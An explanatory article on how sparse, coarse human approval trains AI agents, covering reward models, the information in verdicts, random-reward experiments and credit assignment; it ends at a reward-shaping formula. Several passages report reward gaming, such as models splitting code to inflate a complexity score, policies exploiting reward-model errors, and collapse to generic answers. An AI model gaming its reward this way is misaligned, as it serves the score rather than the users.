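# How sparse, coarse human approval shapes the behaviour of learned agents

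## How approval enters training

In training from human approval, a person judges what an agent did, and a training procedure uses that verdict to change what the agent is likely to do next time. The verdict can be just a thumb up or down, or a single click to accept or reject a long piece of work. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chat assistants and coding tools, collect these verdicts from paid raters and ordinary users.

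Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to arrange a budget meeting for twelve people. The assistant reads the calendars, picks a date, books a room, drafts an agenda, copies figures from a spreadsheet, sends the invitations and files the papers. The job takes forty steps, and at each step the assistant could have done something else. At the end, the user looks over the result for a minute and presses accept or reject, without commenting on any single step. If the assistant copied last year's budget figure at step 17 and did everything else well, the user may spot the error and reject the whole job, or miss it and accept the whole job.

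### Agent, policy, episode and reward

In this example, the assistant is the agent, the system that acts. The user is the principal, the person the agent acts for and is judged by. An episode is one complete attempt, from the request to the click. The reward is the number that training uses to make behaviour more or less likely, such as 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives each possible action a probability. For example, it might give booking the small room a 70% chance and booking the large one 30%.

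Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning that trains agents by reward. The agent tries actions, partly at random, and training makes those that led to high reward more probable and those that led to low reward less probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. It can turn the heater on or off, and it receives a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first its choices are nearly random and the temperature swings widely. Over many episodes, heating a cold room brings more reward than leaving it cold, so the thermostat learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold, even though nobody programmed that rule.

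The policy gives each choice a probability, so similar requests produce somewhat different runs. If the office assistant instead booked the small room in every episode, users' verdicts could not show whether they would have preferred the large one. Users accept some runs and reject others, and choices that appear more often in accepted runs become more likely. Policy-gradient methods, the usual algorithms for this, make small changes to the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine the probabilities.

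Lambert describes a few ways in which training a language model differs from training the thermostat. Training starts from a model that can already write, not from a random policy. In the standard setup, a whole answer counts as one action and receives one reward, even though the model produces it word by word, and the answer doesn't affect which question comes next. The office assistant falls between the two cases. It starts out competent and gets one verdict at the end, but its early actions, such as booking the small room, change the situation it faces later.

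### Three routes from a verdict to the agent

A verdict can reach a learned agent directly as reward, through a second model that predicts verdicts, or as a label on stored examples.

The direct route is easiest to see at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model proposes the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post with two colleagues at the company, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion earns on average

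0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so showing it pays only when *p* is above one in four. Had the company chosen 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would be one in two. The same clicks would then have taught the model to keep quiet more often, which means that the designer's choice of numbers shapes the agent along with the user's verdict.

By Cursor's own figures, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. This is consistent with a model that has become more selective, as the reward encourages, but it is weaker evidence that programmers got more done. The method also needs fresh data, because the calculation holds only for actions that the current policy produced. After each update, the company has to release the new version to users and wait for their responses. Jain said each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours on a product that handled over 400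 million requests a day. An assistant that finishes a few thousand forty-step jobs a week would supply far fewer verdicts.

Where people cannot judge at anything like that rate, developers train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict the verdict on new behaviour. Typically a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the choices:

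P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of about 73%, and a lead of two about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The model can then score any number of new answers without a person, and reinforcement learning uses those scores as reward.

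Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) covers both training against a reward model and training directly on human judgements. Many writers use the name only for the version with a reward model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, describes its two critical components as reward modelling and then fine-tuning with the learned reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose recipe Lambert treats as canonical, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

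The drawback of a reward model is that it trains the agent on predicted approval. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on coding agents, argues that users' intentions are too varied for a reward model to capture. The model reduces them to a fixed proxy that loses information, and a stronger policy tends to exploit the difference. Developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, which limits how far the agent can exploit errors in the scores but doesn't correct them.

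A company can also keep logs of past episodes, attach each verdict to its log, and train on the archive. The simplest method is rejection fine-tuning, which *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes as widely adopted. It discards the rejected attempts and trains the model to imitate the accepted ones. The office assistant would learn to reproduce accepted runs step by step, including the wrong budget figure in any run where the user missed it. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), an algorithm for single thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, also learns from rejected runs. It makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does something similar with pairs of answers and needs no separate reward model.

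Some methods combine these routes. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fit a reward model to people's comparisons of robot runs and use it to score every run in the archive. They then train the policy to reproduce every run, good or bad, given its scores. At deployment, the operator inputs high scores, and the policy produces the kind of behaviour that went with high scores in the archive.

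### Sparse, coarse, delayed and noisy

People who complain that a click is a poor teacher may have any of four defects in mind, and the defects can occur separately.

An approval signal is sparse when it is rare compared with the number of decisions it is meant to cover. Suppose the office assistant's only feedback comes from a supervisor who picks one of the forty steps at random and immediately gives it an accurate mark out of 100. The signal is sparse because the other thirty-nine steps get no mark, even though the one mark is detailed, prompt and correct.

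A signal is coarse when it has so few possible values that different behaviours get the same verdict. Lambert's thermostat receives a number immediately after every action, and the number is always right if its thermometer is accurate. But the number is 1 at both 69° and 71°, and 0 at both 67° and 40°. An accept-or-reject verdict is just as coarse, because it can carry at most one bit of information.

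Delay is the time between a decision and its verdict. If a supervisor marks all forty steps accurately out of 100 and sends the marks the next morning, the signal is delayed but has none of the other defects. A signal is noisy when the same behaviour can get different verdicts for reasons unrelated to its quality. For example, a supervisor might mark every step out of 100 on the spot, but give one step 60 before lunch and an identical step 80 after it.

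The click at the end of the office task has all of these defects. It is a single verdict on forty decisions, with only two possible values. It comes thirty-nine steps after the first step, and it depends on whether the user happened to check the spreadsheet. People accept such a signal in large part because it takes less effort to collect. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) points out that judging whole attempts takes fewer human interactions than labelling every action.

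Papers use "sparse" and "delayed" in conflicting ways. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates two meanings of "delayed reward". One is a single 0 or 1 at the end of a chess match, which it also calls sparse. The other is a reward for one particular move that arrives some moves later. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) reserves "delayed" for reward that comes only at the end of an episode and "sparse" for reward that comes neither immediately nor at the end. Under the second paper's definitions, the office verdict is delayed but not sparse.

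*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) formally defines reward density as the share of all possible moves from one situation to another that earn more than the base reward, which is usually zero. Rewards are sparse if that share is above zero but far below one. This measure is based on how often moves succeed, while the definition above is based on how often the agent receives a verdict, so the two can classify the same task differently. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) simulate a billiards player that gets 1 for a shot that pockets a ball and 0 for any other. They treat the reward as sparse because most shots earn nothing. But every shot receives a verdict, so in the sense that matters for human approval, the signal is coarse but not sparse.

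Sources disagree about how noisy human approval is in practice. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes human feedback in RLHF as very sparse but typically informative and accurate, and gives this as part of the reason RLHF works. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), calls the feedback noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. The amount of noise depends largely on how a developer gathers the feedback. A paid rater comparing two short answers side by side has little else to attend to, unlike a user at work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that training Cursor's larger coding agent on user responses is noisy enough to need large batches of data before any progress shows. They expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer,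 because the user will be judging a complete outcome. The missed budget figure is a reason to doubt that this forecast holds for every long task.

Some of the noise enters when software infers approval or disapproval from behaviour. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to building a system like Cursor's, the editor records a rejection if the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if they only looked away to answer the phone. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses a more cautious method, in which a language model first decides whether a user's reaction is a clear judgement and sets aside silence, sarcasm, hedging and thanks for the effort. Only clear reactions receive a score, with four possible values from 0 for wrong to 100 for exactly right. This filter should reduce noise, but it makes the signal sparser because many users will never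 react clearly.

### Approval and automatic checks

Approval is a person's judgement, but many agents learn instead from an automatic check, such as a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on code. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the standard form of the reward as 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Lambert describes a procedure that samples several answers to each question, adjusts the model towards the correct ones, and repeats.

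A passed test can be as sparse and coarse a signal as a click on accept, with one binary result for hundreds of lines of code. Experiments with automatic tests can therefore show how an agent responds to rare binary feedback, whether it comes from a person or a program. *Seq@K* (2026) ran one such experiment on models already in use, not models in training. It let them try coding problems up to five times and told them after each failure only that they had failed. On two sets of problems, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher with this feedback than with five independent tries. For two other models the difference was at most 3.3 points. The paper attributes Sonnet's gain to its ability to work out why its code had failed, which would mean that the value of the coarse feedback depended partly on the agent receiving it.

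Automatic checks and human judges fail in different cases. *Soft-SVeRL* calls automatic rewards reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the policy. That is fair for comparisons with a known answer, but less so for looser measures. Jackson and colleagues mention models that learn to split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. In the office task, a script could confirm that all twelve invitations went out and that the budget figure matches the current spreadsheet. It would catch the error at step 17 every time, but it would also pass an invitation so curt that the user would have rejected it immediately.

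### The electorate as principal

Voters are in much the same position as the user with two buttons. An officeholder makes thousands of decisions over a term, and in the simplest account voters can only keep or replace them at the end. Political scientists describe this choice with a retention rule, usually a minimum level of performance that the officeholder must reach to stay. The vote is sparse and coarse, comes years after the early decisions, and is noisy when voters respond to events the officeholder did not cause. The analogy with machine learning rests only on this shared structure. A rejection works differently in the two cases, because training changes the policy of the same assistant, whereas an election defeat puts a different person in office.

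## How much information an approval carries

The user's click on accept or reject can teach the office assistant something only if it could have gone the other way. Information theory measures how much in bits. An outcome that had probability *q* gives −log₂ *q* bits when it happens, so a result with a 50% chance gives 1 bit and a result with a chance of 1 in 1,024 gives 10. The entropy of a verdict is the average of this over its possible values. If users accept a share *p* of jobs, it is

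H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

| Share accepted | Bits from an accept | Bits from a reject | Average per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

Each rejection carries more information as rejections become rarer, but not enough to make up for their rarity. At a 99% acceptance rate, a hundred verdicts give about as much information as eight verdicts at 50%, which is a problem for agents whose users grant nearly every permission request. This calculation depends only on how often each answer occurs, so it also applies to a vote to keep or replace an officeholder.

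### Noise and finer scales

Entropy is only a ceiling. It counts all the variation in the verdicts, including variation that has nothing to do with how well the agent did. Suppose half of all jobs are good, and a hurried user gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, on good and bad jobs alike. The verdicts still split evenly and still have an entropy of 1 bit, but their information about quality is

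1 − H(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits.

If hurried users give the wrong verdict 20% of the time, it takes at least 3.6 of their verdicts, on average, to match the information in one reliable verdict. The majority verdict of three such users is still wrong about 10% of the time. At an error rate of 50%, a verdict carries no information because it is no better than a coin toss.

Real errors are rarely so even. Suppose 20% of jobs contain a mistake like the copied budget figure, and the user catches half of them and never rejects a good job. A user who caught every mistake would supply H(0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits per verdict, but this user supplies about 0.27. Missing half the mistakes removes more than half the information, because every accept leaves some doubt about whether the job was good.

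A finer rating scale can carry more information. A five-point rating carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and only if raters use all five points equally often. If 80% of ratings are fives and the rest are spread evenly over the other four points, the entropy drops to about 1.12 bits, little more than the 1 bit of a balanced yes-or-no answer.

### Good questions and single tries

The value of a verdict also depends on which question it answers. Suppose there are 1,024 ways to arrange the budget meeting and the user wants only one. Someone who could ask the user any yes-or-no question would need ten, because each well-chosen question ("Is it one of the first 512?") halves the candidates. If 20% of the answers were wrong, finding the right arrangement reliably would take at least 36 questions on average.

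An agent in training can't usually ask such questions. It does the job one way and learns whether the user approves. If it never repeats itself, it needs about 512 tries on average to find the way the user approves of. The first try has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success and gives only about 0.011 bits of information on average, because a rejection rules out only one candidate.

A blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, reports 60 small training runs on a problem of this type, in which a model had to learn one number between 1 and *N*. The theory predicts that a model shown the number needs about the same few episodes whatever *N* is, while a model told only "right" or "wrong" needs a number of episodes proportional to *N*. The post reports that the runs matched this prediction. However, it at one point describes the second model's feedback as "too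 high/too low", which would make the problem much easier, because the model could halve the range with each guess and find one number among 1,024 in about ten guesses.

The figure of 512 is correct only if the 1,024 behaviours have nothing in common, so it is too pessimistic for most real tasks. If the user rejects a run because the room was too small, the rejection is also evidence against every other plan with that room. A model that generalises this way learns more from each try, provided it can identify the room as the reason.

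Outside advice can also replace tries. In *On Bits and Bandits*, Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024) study how information reduces regret, the reward an agent loses by not making the best choice from the start. For an agent that chooses among *K* options over *T* rounds and gathers at most *R* bits about which is best, they prove that worst-case regret is at least of the order of √(*TK* log *K* / *R*). Gathering four times as many bits halves this lower bound. In the meeting example, a colleague who narrows the options to 64 plans supplies 4 bits and cuts the average search from about 512 tries to about 32.

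### The dispute over bits per episode

Since 2025, researchers have argued over what this arithmetic means for language models. Toby Ord made the pessimistic case in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in huge amounts of text.

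Ord estimates that a model learns about 3 bits from each token for most of pre-training. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes some 16 bits, but a model that already knows the language can predict much of that. A pass-or-fail task in reinforcement learning gives at most 1 bit per episode. Ord puts current reasoning episodes at over 10,000 tokens, which works out to less than 0.0001 bits per token. He guesses that a task that takes a person an hour or two needs about a million tokens, or less than 0.000001 bits per token. Because each token takes roughly the same computation in either stage, he concludes that reinforcement learning on the longest tasks offers something like a millionth as much information for the same computation.

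A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit per episode, and only when the model passes half the time. If a model that knows nothing must guess the next token out of 100,000, showing it the right token gives 16.6 bits, while telling it only whether its guess was right gives about 0.0002 bits on average. The information per episode rises as the pass rate approaches 50%, then falls as the model becomes reliable. This is a good reason to start reinforcement learning from a model that already succeeds fairly often, and to make the tasks harder as it improves. Ord adds that the decline at high pass rates could make it hard to raise a model's reliability above 99%.

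Graded rewards can help when successes are too rare. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on arithmetic problems whose answers had many decimal places. The models so rarely gave the exact answer that a reward of 1 or 0 made training unstable. The researchers instead scored each answer between 0 and 1 by how close it was, and the models then improved steadily when the rewards were correct. Ord allows for such rewards but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from each.

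A related argument starts from the way the training algorithm uses the reward. In basic policy-gradient training, the update from one episode is

∇ log π(*a*|*s*) · *A*.

The first factor is the change in parameters that would make the agent's own actions *a* in situations *s* more probable. The second, *A*, is the advantage, a single number for how much better the episode scored than expected. The verdict enters only through *A*, so it determines whether the update makes those actions more or less probable, and by how much. *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (Lu, 2025) summarises an analysis in which Yingru Li concludes that this number can carry at most log₂ *B* bits, where *B* is the number of episodes in a batch. For a batch of 64, that limit is 6 bits. The usual figure of about one bit therefore comes from the two-valued verdict, not from the algorithm. A separate advantage for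 each step would raise the limit, but someone would have to work out how much credit each step deserved.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, predicts from the same idea that if training supplies few bits, the model needs little room to store them. The company tested this with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. One experiment used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The smallest add-on for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had 3 million parameters, and training it worked as well as training the whole model.

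The result fits the prediction, but it is a weak test of the bit count. Three million parameters can store far more than 320,000 bits, so the experiment would have come out the same if the model had learned several bits from each attempt. A stricter test would shrink the add-on until learning got worse and check whether that happened near the predicted size.

A single success can carry much more than one bit of information, because the limit of one bit per episode applies only to the average. If an agent succeeds once in a million tries, that success carries about 20 bits. But the agent needs roughly a million attempts to see it, and the average is still only about 0.00002 bits per attempt. The size of a rare success therefore matters less as a reply to the pessimists than for how a developer should use the success once it appears. Group-based training, which scores each attempt against others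 at the same question, gives a lone success extra weight.

A better reply is that verdicts carry few bits, but those bits are more relevant to the task. Most of what a model learns by predicting text has nothing to do with whether it will book the right room, whereas an accurate verdict bears directly on that. If a pre-trained model already behaves correctly one time in four, it needs only 2 more bits to do so every time, and a handful of verdicts could supply them. Learning English from accepts and rejects would take far more bits than users could ever provide. On this account, the shortage of bits explains why reinforcement learning can change a capable model quickly but does so little for an incapable one. Ord concedes part of the point, noting that the exact wording of a hasty online comment is worth little to anyone. The reply is weaker for human approval than for automatic checks, because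 a hurried user's verdict depends partly on whether the user was paying attention.

Both sides agree that verdicts supply few bits, but they disagree about the consequences. Ord hypothesises that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in the areas that developers train on and little improvement elsewhere. In a follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates the computation required from charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. With 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning, the o1 model's score on a maths competition rose from about 33% to 66%. With 100 times more for thinking while answering, it rose from about 20% to 80%. He infers that matching the second gain through training would take 10,000 times more computation, and says this fits the information argument. It may, but slow gains could have other causes, and the charts come from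 one company and cover only a few benchmarks. They also measure skill at the trained tasks, so they can't show whether the learning was narrow.

### Training on random rewards

Experiments with random rewards are hard to explain for any account that measures learning by the information in the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model, by giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. This reward has an entropy of 1 bit but carries no information about correctness. Yet after 300 training steps, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, had risen by 21.4 percentage points. It rose by 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded, and by 24.1 when the rewarded answers were those that matched a wrong solution. Reward probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0.1% produced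 similar gains at different speeds, while never giving a reward produced no change.

The effect depended heavily on the model. Of the ten that Shao and colleagues tried, the smaller maths-specialised Qwen model also gained from random rewards, though more slowly. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under random or incorrect rewards. The effect also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data ended, rewards not based on correct answers changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewards for correct answers did clearly better.

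Shao and colleagues identified a habit that training might be strengthening, which they call code reasoning. The Qwen maths model often works through a problem by writing Python code, although it cannot run the code. Before training, it did this in about 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of them right, against 28.0% of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers using code to over 90%. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter post on the paper, describes much of the training on these models as helping them use code reasoning more.

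The shift towards the more accurate style can explain only about half of the gain. If each style's accuracy had stayed fixed, raising that style's share of answers from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and raising it to 100% would have added fewer than 12. The rest of the gain must have other causes, such as fewer mistakes within each style or more answers in the format the test expects. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the starting scores in several papers of this kind, and argue that training should at least beat what a model achieves with a few worked examples in its prompt. Wu and colleagues found that much of the Qwen maths model's apparent gain only brought it up to the score it already reached without the standard chat formatting.

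Coin tosses can push a model in a consistent direction, even though the pushes towards and away from each answer ought to cancel out. In their revised paper of 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how far a training update can move a token's probability, usually to within 20% of its earlier value. Wu and colleagues give a worked example. Under random rewards, clipping on average pushes a token's probability back up when it falls below the lower limit and back down when it rises above the upper limit. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and gets little net push either way. Over many updates, the model becomes even more likely to write what it was already likely to write.

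*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, the 2025 paper finds the clipping bias too small to act as a training signal and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* itself argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers.

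Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards on MATH-500 mostly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieve answers it had already memorised. When they showed the model the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. For problems published after the model's release, it completed none this way. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it.

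Memorisation probably explains much of the Qwen result, but later work makes it unlikely to explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used freshly generated word problems and copies of one OLMo model saved at different points in its training. Neither correct nor random rewards helped a very early copy. For a copy from the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3. For a slightly later copy, saved after the developers had begun training the model on more selective, task-focused text, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%.

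This last average depended heavily on luck. Four of the eight runs produced most of the gain, ending between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve copies from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three. A developer who kept the best run would be using correct answers to choose it, and choosing one run out of eight can add up to 3 bits of information that the rewards did not contain.

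In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two copies of the model on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The copy from the end of pre-training gained 0.6 points on average from one set of answers and 2.9 from another, while the slightly later copy gained 4.5 and 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must lie in what each copy had already learned. The researchers also replaced the questions with random tokens. The best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when they kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, but no run exceeded 23% without it. A reminder of the kind of task was apparently enough to bring out an ability the model already had.

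*Checking the Checkers* considers the cause unsettled, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Whichever explanation is right, the information in a verdict limits how much the agent can learn from it, but not how much training changes the agent. The rest of the change comes from what the model was already inclined to do, including habits that nobody chose to reward. If the office assistant improves after a month of training on accepts and rejects, it hasn't necessarily learned what its users wanted. The developer could check by training a second copy on the same runs with the verdicts randomly shuffled, ideally repeating this with several shuffles, and comparing the results.

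## How one verdict is credited to many decisions

Even an accurate verdict doesn't show which decisions led to it. If the user rejects the budget meeting because of the figure copied at step 17, the click records only the rejection. Researchers use the term credit assignment for working out which decisions were responsible for a verdict. Within a single episode, the standard training algorithms treat all forty decisions alike, and they rely on many episodes to identify the ones that mattered.

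### The same push for every decision

Policy-gradient training tries to raise the average reward, *J*. Write τ for a complete run, *R*(τ) for its reward and *P*(τ) for the probability that the current policy produces it. Then *J* is the sum of *P*(τ)*R*(τ) over all possible runs. Only *P* depends on the model's parameters, and calculus gives ∇*P* = *P* ∇log *P*, so

∇*J* = E[*R*(τ) ∇log *P*(τ)],

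where E means the average over runs that the policy produces. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and of events outside its control, such as a colleague declining. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the outside events drop out because the parameters don't affect their probabilities. For the office task this leaves

∇*J* = E[*R*(τ) · (∇log π(*a*₁|*s*₁) + … + ∇log π(*a*₄₀|*s*₄₀))].

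This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Williams published in 1992. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write it out for language models, where the reward is 0 for every token except the last, which gets the reward for the whole answer. The number *R* multiplies all forty terms. If the reward is 1 for accept and 0 for reject, an accepted run makes every choice in it more probable, right or wrong, and a rejected run changes nothing.

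The choices all get the same weight, but their scores don't all move by the same amount. In a simple model of a two-way choice, the update moves the chosen option's score in proportion to 1 minus that option's probability. If the assistant books the small room, which it had given a 70% chance, an accept moves that room's score by 0.3 units. If it books the large room, which it had given a 30% chance, an accept moves that room's score by 0.7 units.

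Averaging over many runs separates the decisions that affect approval from those that don't. Suppose that at step 17 the assistant is equally likely to copy the right figure or the wrong one, and that users accept 80% of runs with the right figure and 40% of runs with the wrong one. The assistant also chooses a blue or grey heading for the agenda, and no user cares about the colour. In one accepted run, the chosen figure and the chosen heading each get a push of 0.5. Over many runs, the average push towards the right figure is 0.1, while the pushes towards blue and grey cancel out.

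It takes about 56 episodes for the average push on the figure to reach twice its random error. By then, about two of the other thirty-nine decisions would look just as important by chance, even if none affected the verdict.

### Baselines and groups

Developers reduce this randomness by subtracting a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward. Users in the example accept 60% of runs overall, so the baseline is 0.6. An accept then counts as +0.4 and a reject as −0.6, so the agent now also learns from rejected runs. The average push on the figure is still 0.1, but it stands out from the noise after about 20 episodes instead of 56.

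The baseline leaves the average update unchanged because the probabilities of all the choices add up to 1. Raising one lowers others, so the average of ∇log π over the policy's own choices is zero, and multiplying it by a constant still gives zero. Han and Hu explain that this requires a baseline that does not depend on the answer it is applied to. A developer can meet this condition by sampling several answers to one question and comparing each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

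Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses almost the same comparison. It subtracts the average reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).

If four of eight attempts pass, GRPO gives each pass an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one passes, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Han and Hu show that without the division by the standard deviation, comparing an attempt with the group mean, as GRPO does, differs only by a constant factor from comparing it with the mean of the other attempts.

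They also identify a common case in which the group average alone introduces bias. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model often compute slightly different probabilities, so developers reweight each token to correct for this. Many also cap the weights, but then the average of the correction terms is no longer zero, and the update can drift in a direction that the rewards don't justify.

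The older alternative to group comparison is a critic, a second model that predicts the final reward from a point partway through the run. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) shows that with a perfect critic and a pass-or-fail reward, each step's advantage equals how much that step changes the probability of success. If a run has a 70% chance of acceptance before step 17, and copying the wrong figure reduces it to 45%, that step's advantage is −0.25. A heading that leaves the probability unchanged has an advantage of 0. But a critic for language models has to judge unfinished answers, which Han and Hu describe as often difficult.

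Pang and Wang also prove that, with large groups, GRPO's average update points in the same direction as the perfect critic's. Its size differs by a factor of 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the pass rate for the question. The factor is about 10 at a 1% pass rate and 2 at 50%. GRPO can therefore reward useful steps without anyone labelling them. But the proof covers only the average update, and within any one attempt a useless step still gets as much credit as a decisive one.

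When every attempt in a group gets the same verdict, each reward equals the group average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. For a group of eight, the probability of this is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸.

| Pass rate | All verdicts alike, group of 8 | All verdicts alike, group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | almost never |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |

The figures for 90% and 99% are the same as for 10% and 1%, so a reliable agent produces as many uninformative groups as a poor one. Pang and Wang filter out these groups and call this crucial both early in training, when accuracy is low, and late, when it is high. Filtering keeps uninformative groups from diluting an update, but someone still has to produce and judge them. At a 1% pass rate, a developer needs about 13 groups of eight, or 104 attempts, to get one informative group.

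Group comparison suits automatic checks and reward models better than busy users, few of whom would read eight write-ups of the same budget meeting. With one verdict per request, a developer has to compare runs across different requests, so some of the difference in their verdicts will come from how hard each request was.

### Finding a first success

Suppose a job contains ten two-way choices and the user accepts it only if all ten are right. An agent that chooses at random has a 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) chance of success. In 1,024 independent tries, it has a 37% chance of never succeeding, and it needs about 3,070 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. Until the first success, every verdict is the same, so group comparison gives no update. If the user instead marked each choice right or wrong, the agent could correct all its mistakes on the second try.

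Prior ability helps a great deal. An agent that gets each choice right 90% of the time gets all ten right in 35% of its tries, but it would get forty such choices right only 1.5% of the time. An agent with a high average can also fail almost every run because of a single choice. If it makes nine choices perfectly but takes the right option on the tenth only once in a thousand runs, its pass rate is 0.1%.

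Exploration means trying actions whose value the agent doesn't yet know. Developers can encourage it with a bonus for rarely tried actions or for situations whose outcome the agent predicts badly. The bonus doesn't depend on a verdict, so it can guide the agent before its first success. But it also rewards novelty when the user doesn't want any. An office assistant that explores by booking unusual rooms for a twelve-person meeting can inconvenience everyone attending.

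A developer can also give partial credit. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, trained small GPT-2 language models on five simple tasks, such as naming opposites and copying text. With a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward stayed near zero through 100,000 episodes. When the reward instead measured how close the model's answer was in meaning to a stronger model's answer, the reward rose on every task.

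This is limited evidence that the model learned the tasks from the graded reward, because each reward's average is on its own scale. A model can raise its similarity score without giving more correct answers. When the task was to turn a positive sentence into a negative one, the similarity score jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there while the model's answers lost nearly all their variety. Plashchinsky acknowledges that generic answers can score well.

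### Rewards along the way

Intermediate rewards can also change what the agent learns to do. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In early experiments they rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. A trainer's praise can create the same kind of loop if the agent treats it as reward.

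Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. A developer chooses a potential Φ, a number for how promising each situation *s* is, and pays the agent for changes in it:

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

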